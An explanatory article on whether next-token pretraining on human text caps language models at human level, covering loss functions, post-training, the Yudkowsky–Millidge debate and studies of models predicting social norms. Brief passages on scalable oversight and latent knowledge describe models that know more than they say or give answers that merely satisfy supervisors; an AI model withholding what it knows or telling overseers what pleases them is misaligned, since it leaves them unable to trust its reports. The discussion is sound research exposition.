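# Human judgement in pretraining data, and whether it holds AI models to human level

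## What a model learns by predicting human text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, most of it written by people. Besides grammar and facts, the corpus contains what its writers liked, approved of, advised against and got wrong, and a model has to learn much of this to predict the text well. Researchers disagree about whether learning from people in this way limits a model to human level. The answer matters most to anyone who must supervise a model that may know more than they do.

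### Next-token prediction and its loss

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each position in a training document the model takes the preceding tokens as context and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Its score then depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really came next. This score is the cross-entropy loss, which Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, write for a word w after a context c as

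L = −log q(w | c)

where q is the model's probability. A probability of 1 on the right word gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. After each batch of text the training procedure nudges the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Suppose ten people finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and seven write "Sydney" while three write "Canberra". Nothing in the context tells the writers apart, so the model has to settle on one probability q for "Sydney" and 1 − q for "Canberra". Its average loss over the ten is

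−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.69 for an even split (q = 0.5). It rises to 1.39 for near-certainty in the majority answer (q = 0.99), because the loss is large for each of the three people who answered differently. The minimum is 0.61, at q = 0.7, which is the share of people who wrote "Sydney". The same holds for any number of continuations. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general result that the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

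The capital of Australia is Canberra, but the loss has no term for correctness. Context can change the prediction. If a sentence naming the capital appears in an atlas, nearly every writer puts "Canberra", so the best prediction shifts toward that answer.

Real models only approximate this ideal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that they should at least get their overall confidence right. If a model were systematically overconfident, scaling down its high probabilities would lower the loss, so training ought to find that correction. They cite GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training. They also show that a model trained on error-free text can still make mistakes. If facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, and 20% of them appear only once in the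 training text, the pretrained model can be expected to get at least about 20% of them wrong.

Matching the spread of human answers in each context is harder. Groot and colleagues used a collection of 55 passages in which about 40 people had guessed each next word. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the smallest GPT-2 was 0.61 from the human guesses. Two halves of the human group were 0.44 apart, so much, but not all, of GPT-2's distance is sampling noise. Further training on the full set of guesses reduced GPT-2's distance to 0.55. Ordinary text usually contains only one continuation for a given context, so a model has to infer the spread from similar contexts.

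### How judgements get into the text

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used automatic classifiers to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, user reviews 1.9% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. People mostly say what they think in these formats, which together made up about a third of the corpus, compared with 2.7% for academic writing.

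Some of these judgements are explicit, as when a blogger calls a law unjust. Others are indirect. Advice on how to turn down a wedding invitation assumes a view of what would be rude, and the rating on a two-star review links the review's wording to a verdict. People also judge what is worth writing about. They post about buses that never came much more often than buses that arrived on time, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens.

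Developers then select again, so the "human text" a model learns from is always a particular mixture. Wettig and colleagues found that one popular filter, which keeps pages that look educational, cut user reviews from 1.9% to 0.2% of the corpus and raised encyclopaedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. Another filter raised comment sections to 12.4%.

An early experiment showed that prediction alone can make a model represent praise and blame. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews with no task except predicting the next byte, roughly the next character. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Applying a threshold to that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units.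 When the researchers held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the model wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly. Presumably the unit formed because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the reviewer's next words.

Models also seem to learn moral judgement from human text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found that models internally organise moral judgements much as people do, without any explicit moral teaching. It also cites evidence that mostly English training text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, rich societies, so a model mainly learns the judgement of the people who wrote the most text.

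### After pretraining

A model that has been through pretraining and nothing more is a base model. It continues text, and if the text is a question it may well continue with more questions. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant or agent. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe the standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the desired answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs by how much people would like them. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from the base model. The best solution to that trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

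(base model's probability) × exp(β × reward)

where a larger β means a weaker tie to the base model. Say the reward model scores "Canberra" one point above "Sydney". At β = 1 the 30% answer rises to 54%, and at β = 5 to 98%. Human text sets the starting proportions, and modest pressure can overturn them.

This pressure also narrows the range of views a model expresses. When Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training they also became worse at arguing the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to that side. An assistant's opinions are therefore weak evidence of what it learned in pretraining. A test of pretraining needs a base model or some way to separate the effects of pretraining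 from those of later training.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, and changing it requires no training. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the Australian example, the split stays at 70 to 30 at T = 1 and becomes 84 to 16 at T = 0.5. Near zero, the model always answers "Sydney". A low temperature therefore makes the output resemble a majority vote of the writers rather than a sample of them, which helps when the majority is right.

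### What "human level" means, and on which tasks

Whether a model is at human level depends on which humans it is compared with. The usual comparisons are with an average person, the best person, and the combined answers of a crowd, and these can give different results on the same test. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a standard test of reading emotions, with 36 photographs of people's eyes and four possible descriptions for each. GPT-4o averaged 90%. The 17,680 people in the comparison data averaged 71%, and the best of them scored 100%. When the researchers formed groups and had each group vote, groups of people beat groups of GPT-4o runs.

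Crowds do well because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) note that the combined estimates of many lay people often beat an individual expert's. In their experiments with models, discussion helped mixed groups but not groups of copies of a single model.

Each yardstick also depends on whom the testers recruit. To represent the ordinary person, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting the percentage that a system outperforms. It mentions beating the top scorer as a harder test, but a sample's maximum is difficult to estimate statistically. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill at planning AI experiments, uses the best human attempt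 on each task as its expert baseline. At least two experts attempted each task, so beating the baseline can mean beating the better of two specialists, which is an achievement but some way from beating the best in the world.

Whether a model can do better than people depends as much on the kind of task as on the standard of comparison. On some tasks the right answer is a human judgement, such as whether people find it rude to take a phone call at a funeral. A model can guess the general opinion better than any single person does, but it can't do better than the whole population, because the population's opinion is the answer. Other tasks, such as doing a sum, playing chess or writing a program that passes its tests, have results that someone can check against the world. On these tasks a model can do better than everyone, and people can confirm that it has.

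Tasks are hard to supervise when an answer exists but nobody can readily check it. Examples include judging whether a very long program hides a deliberate flaw, or whether a research plan will produce useful results in ten years. A supervisor who grades such work by their own opinion will mark a correct answer wrong whenever that opinion is wrong, and training on those grades pulls the model towards the supervisor's errors. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, for example by having other AI systems criticise or debate it. Some work can also be made easier to check, as when someone rewrites a proof that only a few specialists can follow in a form that a computer can verify.

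### People against models at the training task

Pretraining directly prepares a model for only one task, predicting the next token, and models passed people at it years ago. Each prediction can be checked against the document. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in random web text and showed them the right one after each guess. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice helped little, as the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

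Part of the gap may exist because tokens often split words in odd places. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. A second game, with 54 people, tried to measure whole probability distributions. Players could not write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so they saw two candidates, one real and one from a small GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than even that small GPT-2 on the resulting estimate. The estimate is rough because players had only eleven levels of confidence to choose from and people tend to be bad at stating probabilities.

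Models beat both the average person and the best player in the sample on this task. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript, in which an ensemble of 50 people scored 28%, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Predicting text better did not make GPT-2 a better writer than a person, because writing requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones, including names and facts that most people have never come across.

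By 2026 the gap had become a nuisance for psychologists. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers had used language models to estimate how unexpected each word is. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that models that were better at predicting words also matched reading times better until about 2022, when the relation reversed. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews work finding that this reversal happens whether a model improves through greater size or more training text.

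Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models' predictions and readers' expectations to the models' memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model expects "Tupelo", while many readers would only expect the name of some city. Models, unlike readers, can also recall every earlier word of a long text. The proposed remedies include training on far less text, weakening the models' memory, and raising the temperature to spread out their predictions. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary, but it would explain why the mismatch is marked on proper names and worse in larger models.

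The results differ when people say what they expect instead of just reading. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared models with a dataset in which at least 100 people had typed the next word for each of 3,085 sentence openings. Larger models generally ranked those guesses better than smaller ones did, but even the best-fitting model gave them too little probability. It gave a word that three in four people had typed a probability of about one in four. Pretraining scores a model only on predicting the word the writer used, which can differ from readers' guesses because the writer may have looked up facts that readers don't know.

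## The argument over whether prediction stops at human level

A model can beat people at guessing the next token without beating them at anything else, and the argument for a human-level ceiling starts from this gap. If a model learns by imitating human text, abilities that no writer has seem useless for that task, so training should never produce them. Critics of this argument and defenders of more careful versions of it agree on how pretraining works, but they disagree about how much a model has to learn to predict text well and whether all of that learning would show in what it writes.

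### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives the best-known reply in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors, such as "2021, 43, 47". The writer only had to pick two primes, multiply them and put the product first. The model has a harder task, because it is given 2021 and has to factor it to predict 43.

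Suppose every line uses two-digit primes and puts the smaller one first. A model that has learned only that the next entry is a two-digit prime can give all 21 of them equal probability, for a loss of log 21, or 3.04. Simple arithmetic puts the smaller factor of 2021 between 21 and 44, which leaves six candidates and a loss of 1.79. A model that can factor the number has a loss of 0. So the loss keeps falling as the model gets better at factoring, even if the person who made the list never factored anything.

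Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't manage this with large primes. But the example only has to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, which is also true of more ordinary texts. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, while a model has to predict what they found. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a blog post that restates the case against a ceiling, gives the hypothetical example of doctors taking notes on a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors write both down. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

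A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, applies the argument to chess. The web contains many games between chess engines such as Stockfish, which play better than any person. Predicting their moves very well would require playing at their level, even though a person uploaded the games.

Yudkowsky points out that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actress who could reproduce all of a man's mistakes on stage wouldn't have to make them in her own life. Similarly, a model that gives "Sydney" a 70% chance of coming next when casual text names Australia's capital may still have learned from atlases that the capital is Canberra.

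The pseudonymous writer janus had made a broader version of the case in a 2022 essay, which the blogger Scott Alexander discusses in *Janus' Simulators*. On this view, a base model is a simulator that can continue a text as many different characters would, without being any of them. What it can learn is therefore limited by what all the texts in the corpus together imply about the world that produced them, not by the ability of the best writer among them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quotes janus's conclusion that a perfect predictor would be "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts".

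One of janus's examples is the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict recorded actions together with the score they led to. Even if the recorded actions are random, a user can ask for actions that go with a high score and get better play than the recordings show, because one poor run may contain a good opening and another a good finish. The example gives janus's side some support, but the recordings came with scores, and most text has no label for its quality.

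### Asking for someone better

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might match human performance without surpassing it. Sutskever proposed getting better-than-human answers by asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, a model that predicts ordinary people well has learned how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do, and it could use this to work out how a far more capable person would behave.

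Sutskever said that the base model has to be smart enough, and that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Both depend on how well models generalise, meaning how well they handle cases unlike their training data. By November 2025 he was much less impressed by this ability. In a second interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called it fundamental that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He also described pretraining text as the whole world as people project it onto text, noted that the supply is finite, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. None of this retracts the 2023 argument, but that argument asks a model to predict an imagined genius, which is very far from its training data.

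### What a perfect predictor would write

The AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts that better prediction requires learning a great deal about the world, but still expects pretraining to reach a ceiling. He argues that pretraining moves a model towards the distribution of text on the internet. That distribution contains no superintelligent work, so a model that matched it perfectly wouldn't produce any.

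Millidge's example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and nobody has a full solution. Even if a base model had somehow worked one out during training, its task would still be to predict what comes after those words in a document, and the people who write them don't have the solution. They go on to offer a pet theory, make a joke or admit that the problem is open. The training data includes thousands of discussions in which researchers call the problem unsolved, so the model is likely to predict one of these continuations.

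If the model gave half of its probability to the true solution, only half would remain for the continuations that people actually write, so its loss on practically every one of them would rise by log 2, or 0.69. Further training would push the solution's probability back down. A weaker predictor might happen to produce something better than its data, much as a child who has just learned a rule of grammar says "goed". Millidge suggests that more training could remove such accidents, as children eventually learn to say "went". If so, a model's answers could become more ordinary as it gets better at prediction.

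A cleverer prompt doesn't obviously help. Someone could write a prompt that presents itself as the start of a textbook from 2050 explaining how researchers solved alignment. The model's continuation depends on where such a passage is likely to come from, and on today's internet it would probably come from a discussion of prompting tricks or from a crank. A prompt can steer a model towards one part of the corpus, such as careful physics textbooks, only if the corpus contains that part.

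Training the model on questions followed by answers doesn't help either, because the model then predicts what a certain kind of question-answerer would write, and the answerers in the training examples didn't know how to solve alignment. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes the general worry that a model that learns from people's answers may end up predicting what a person would say instead of answering honestly. While a model is poor, better prediction mostly makes its answers more accurate, since most of its mistakes are ones that people wouldn't make. Once the remaining gains come from predicting people's own mistakes, better prediction no longer makes its answers more accurate.

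### What text leaves open

Millidge also questions how much a model could learn about the world from text alone. Many hypotheses can explain the same documents, and even an ideal reasoner who gave each one the right weight might find several about equally likely. This is why scientists run experiments, in which they change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see which explanation fails.

Suppose the doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients. In their notes, patients who receive the drug die more often than those who don't. The drug may be harmful, or it may save some patients who were very likely to die. A model can predict the notes well under either explanation, because both imply more deaths among patients who receive the drug. A good model might distinguish the two if the notes recorded how sick each patient was. Without that information, training a larger model on the same notes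 would not show whether the drug works, but a trial that assigned the drug at random would.

A predictor has to work out the causes behind a text only as far as they affect what people write, so the unqualified claim that it must work them out is too strong. That can still be far more than the writers understand. For example, the doctors' notes might well reveal how the disease spreads from bats.

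David Silver and Richard Sutton study reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think that imitation alone probably can't achieve superhuman intelligence "across many important topics and tasks". One reason they give is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. The other is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing data can't contain them.

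A model that has read the whole literature could be the first to prove a new theorem by combining known ones. Millidge allows for this, but thinks models do it surprisingly badly compared with what a person who remembered the same material could probably do. If a discovery depends on a new measurement, though, a model can't make it from the existing literature alone.

Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago. It might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. An agent trained on data from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained on data from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and they argue that a system that can't do this would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

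The example is convincing about how such an agent would explain things, but less so about everything it could learn. Suppose the old texts included a priest's dated list of eclipses. A model trained on the list would predict it better by learning the cycle that eclipses follow, whatever the priest thought caused them. It might then give the right date for the next eclipse, though it would still explain the cause as a priest would. Models trained only on text from before some date make it possible to test how much a model can learn beyond what the writers of its training text understood.

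Silver and Sutton describe another limit, which comes from how developers train models after pretraining. If experts judge an agent's suggestions without seeing what happens when someone follows them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents for measured results instead, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. Its investor Sequoia Capital says the company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data.

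### Knowing an answer and giving it

Much of the dispute comes from not specifying whether the ceiling applies to what a model has learned or to what it writes. Yudkowsky and janus mostly argue that what a model can learn isn't limited to human level. Millidge's prompt is about output, and its point holds even if the model has learned the solution. Millidge thinks models probably hold some discoveries that nobody has extracted, and janus grants that extracting what a model has learned may not be trivial.

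Alexander's retelling of janus's essay gives a small example of this gap. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The model hadn't learned anything in between. The first prompt looked like the start of a text in which someone gives a poor answer, and the second like the start of one in which someone gives a good answer. A low test score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the ability or that the prompt didn't bring it out. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for attempts to get a model to use what it already knows.

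The super-smart prompt worked on a question that some people can answer well, but Sutskever's proposal depends on it also working on questions that nobody can. The fictional geniuses in the corpus were written by ordinary authors, who can make a character sound brilliant without having brilliant ideas themselves. A model that predicts fiction accurately would do the same, so its imagined genius might give a confident, detailed description of a cancer cure that wouldn't work.

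Millidge's argument doesn't fully rule out Sutskever's hope. Pretraining scores a model only on passages in the corpus, and a long, unusual prompt isn't among them, so the model's response depends on how it generalises. It might respond as if a crank had written the prompt, or it might combine what it has learned about competent people with what it has learned about the problem. The loss on existing text doesn't determine which it will do, so finding out requires experiments on models.

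If a model does know more than it writes, people could also try to read that knowledge from its internal activity. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses this for a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Someone who chose the plan with the happiest-looking people in the predicted footage might pick one in which people only look happy on camera. To tell whether the people would really be happy, they would need access to the model's latent knowledge, its internal understanding of what is going on. People who supervise language models have the same difficulty when an answer that would satisfy them differs from the one the model has reason to think is true.

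### The objective and the finished system

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the training objective has no built-in stopping point at human level, but not that real models will get far past that point. In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explains that he wrote the post to answer people who think imitation can't make a model smarter than the text it imitates. Several commenters accept that answer but object to what readers might conclude from it. One of them sees no reason to think that models of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, will ever come close to perfect prediction.

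Another reply to the post compares prediction to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in strongly encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program trained on the game would most likely learn to play at random and win a third of the time. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore a poor guide to what a system will learn from it.

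How much a skill lowers a model's average loss depends on how often the skill helps. If the first factor in a list like Yudkowsky's made up one token in a million, going from an even guess over 21 primes to perfect factoring would lower the average loss by about 0.000003. A model with limited capacity may do better to use it for something more common. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a similar account of progress, in which growing models approach a fixed distribution of human text and the abilities they still have to learn become narrower and rarer. But it notes that a tiny difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Very little text involves elementary arithmetic, for instance, yet predicting that text requires learning the rules. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to when a model will acquire a rare and valuable skill.

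A commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributes a further, practical objection to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which is that a model can predict well and still write poor long answers. During pretraining a model continues text from the corpus, but when it writes at length it continues its own text, including its mistakes. If it writes that a queen has fallen when the queen is still on the board, it continues as if that were true, and the game drifts into nonsense. This was a fair description of ChatGPT's chess in 2023, but it has held up poorly as a limit on finished systems. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* judges a week with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, to be more productive than a week with a full-time junior software developer.

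Fable has been through extensive post-training, so its success doesn't show what prediction alone can do. Millidge applies the ceiling to a fixed corpus of human writing, and expects reinforcement learning to get past it wherever people can judge results reliably. By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought the question about purely predictive models was academic, because developers were adding so much other training. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that next-token prediction describes a system at only one level, and that people are predictors at a comparable level, since brains predict upcoming sensory input. The ceiling still matters for tasks whose results nobody can judge reliably, because the extra training for those tasks also depends on human opinion.

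### What the two sides expect

Bengio and Conitzer, in *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* (2024), point out that a system at human level may just be imitating people very well, whereas one that clearly exceeds every person must be doing something new. An AI system has since solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry, by borrowing an idea from another field. Like Fable's success, this is evidence against AI being limited to human level, but it doesn't settle whether pretraining is, because the new ability may have come from elsewhere.

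Both sides can accept some superhuman results from pretraining. A base model that learned to play strong chess from Stockfish's games would fit Millidge's view as well as Yudkowsky's, because the data included superhuman play. Both can also expect a model to guess a population's opinion better than any one member does, since the training text contains the opinions of many people.

The two sides disagree about cases where the text contains only human-level attempts. If Millidge is right, a better base model should reproduce the mix of good and bad attempts more accurately, and become more likely to repeat an error that most writers share. Superhuman answers should appear only when something other than prediction selects for them, such as a temperature setting that favours the most common answer, a reward, or a person choosing among outputs. Models should also do worst on questions that people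 could answer only by running a new experiment.

Yudkowsky, janus and Sutskever (as of 2023) would expect a model trained on mediocre work to have learned some of what would make the work better. If they are right, a good prompt or a little extra training should bring that knowledge out. A supervisor who knows less than the model could then get answers better than their own, without having to teach it anything they don't know themselves.

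## Predicting which behaviour people find appropriate

Both sides of the argument expect a model to guess the general opinion better than any one person does. Everyday manners are a good test of this, because the rules about when to laugh, swear or take out a phone are mostly unwritten and change with the situation.

### 555 scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a survey that combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, belching and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender, education and politics, each rated a random selection of the 555 resulting scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). About 40 people rated each scenario, and the researchers used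 the average rating as the ground truth for scoring everyone.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same scenarios to GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The prompt explained the scale, told the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated the scenario, and asked for their average rating to two decimal places, without comment. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. In August they repeated the test with three newer models.

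The researchers then worked out how far each model and each person was from the group's rating on average, ignoring whether they were too high or too low. GPT-4.5 was closer than any of the 555 people. Since people could only answer in whole numbers, they also rounded the models' estimates, which made little difference.

| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat, with rounding |
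|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates tracked the human averages most closely, accounting for 91% of the variation between scenarios, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. But its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's, so it was better at telling which behaviour people mind more and worse at predicting the exact ratings.

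### Why the average is easier to hit than it looks

Each person's rating has two parts:

rating = consensus + personal deviation

Someone who can't stand whistling will rate it low everywhere, and someone who grew up in a loud family may not mind shouting at dinner. The survey by Strimling and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large these deviations are. The typical uncertainty in a scenario's average (its standard error) is 0.32 points. An average of 40 ratings is √40, or about 6.3, times less uncertain than a single rating, so individual ratings vary around the consensus with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

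If the deviations follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is then 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points, from the consensus. A model that estimates the consensus doesn't add personal taste, so it beats the typical person as long as its estimates are off by less than 1.6 points. GPT-4.5's were off by 0.68. Luck is unlikely to close that gap over dozens of scenarios, so only a person whose tastes are unusually close to the average could compete.

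If people's deviations are independent, the same arithmetic implies that the averaged ratings of seven people would be slightly closer to the consensus than GPT-4.5's were, and that four people would be enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.5 still came closer than any individual in the survey. Averaging helps because individual errors cancel out. Majority votes work the same way, including those that can make a chess model better than the players it learned from.

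The comparison may have been unfair to people, because they gave their own opinions while the model had to guess the average rating. Someone who finds swearing in a bar disgusting may give it a 2 even though they know that most people don't mind it. The comparison counts that answer as an error, although the person might have guessed the average correctly if asked.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate a behaviour's appropriateness are reporting what they take the shared norm to be more than their own preference. They cite research showing that people routinely try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements. Their reply is probably right about many ratings, but it's hard to believe it's right about all of them, and the researchers themselves suggest giving people and models the same task.

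A follow-up by members of the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), did that. They collected estimates from 320 people on the same 555 scenarios and compared them with estimates from six models. The models clearly beat the average person and were more accurate than most of the participants. This is a weaker claim than beating all 555 people in the earlier study, but it doesn't depend on counting personal taste as error.

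### Mistakes the models share

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reviews work that describes language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because so many people contributed to the training text. This account assumes that a model accepts a statement more readily the more often people endorse it in writing. But people don't write down a random sample of what they think, and some of the models' mistakes seem to come from this.

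All four models overrated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies, by between 1.5 and 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels often include romantic scenes in cinemas but seldom mention how the rest of the audience felt. All four also underrated mumbling at the movies, by 2 to 3 points. The word "mumble" is mildly disapproving in most contexts, but mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema.

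Another large miss was reading in church, which people rated 6.4 on average and GPT-4.5 rated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 was also about 4 points too low, while GPT-5 was 1.6 too high. The models that predicted low ratings may have treated this as private reading during the service, while the raters thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-4.5's worst miss is harder to explain. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. The three newer models were all within about a point of people's average, so the error seems specific to GPT-4.5.

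The models tended to err in the same direction across all 555 scenarios, and the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. Some of this correlation arises because the researchers scored every model against the same survey averages, so any sampling error in those averages appears as a shared mistake. But the averages are precise enough that this accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1. Most of the overlap therefore seems to be real, and averaging several models would remove less error than averaging several people.

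Strimling and colleagues see the results as evidence against strong versions of the theory that understanding social norms requires bodily experience of social life, since the models did well without any. It's less clear that pretraining explains their performance, because all four models had also been post-trained. A cleaner test is to change the pretraining text and see whether the model's norms change with it, as experiments with altered corpora do.

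Older studies looked for moral judgement inside models rather than in their answers. *AI Psychometrics* describes early work that measured how close a model's internal representation of a statement was to its representations of moral concepts. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in language models, a line through the space of internal representations that runs from acts people condemn to acts they approve of. Such a direction shows that a model separates good from bad acts roughly as people do. The 2025 ratings are a much finer test, because they also measure how closely the model matches people on cases where little is at stake, like reading in class.

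### What people do and what they think is right

Researchers distinguish descriptive norms, which concern how common a behaviour is, from injunctive norms, which concern how far the relevant group approves of it (*AI for identifying social norm violation*). For example, avoiding tax may be common in a place where most people disapprove of it. The survey of 555 scenarios was about appropriateness, so it concerned injunctive norms.

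Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested both kinds indirectly, by asking what happens after someone breaks a rule. They had 871 people in the United States say how observers *would* react and how they *should* react to 450 everyday violations, such as a colleague taking credit for another person's work. The observers could be family and close friends, looser acquaintances or strangers. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the rule-breaker and telling an authority. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

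When the observers knew the rule-breaker, the models were better at predicting answers about what observers would do than answers about what they should do. Rai and colleagues take this to mean that models pick up regularities in behaviour more easily than the expectations behind them. But the raters were only guessing what observers would do, and the study cites evidence that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. A model could match the raters perfectly and still be wrong about what happens in real offices and families. Descriptive norms, unlike injunctive ones, could be checked by counting how often people actually behave in a given way.

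The models did worst on strangers. People expected close friends and family to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. A stranger usually has little standing to scold anyone, and it is often polite to stay out of it. The models predicted punishment in many cases where people expected none. Some open models predicted far too much gossip among acquaintances. When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models' answers tended to shift from gossip to open confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both versions.

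Rai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People may write more about outrage than about everyday restraint, and post-training may also reward decisive moral verdicts. They did not test base models, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

The result is also partly due to the design. Strimling and colleagues asked their models to estimate an average, while Rai and colleagues gave theirs the survey without asking them to answer as a typical American would. Some scenarios also had only three raters, so one person could change the majority answer. That makes the scores noisy, but noise alone wouldn't push the models consistently towards punishment. The models do seem to portray social life as harsher than the people they learned from do, at least when they aren't asked for the average view.

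### Whose norms these are

An average opinion depends on whose opinions are averaged. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not close the gap. The models' answers matched those of some groups especially poorly, including widowed people and people over 65.

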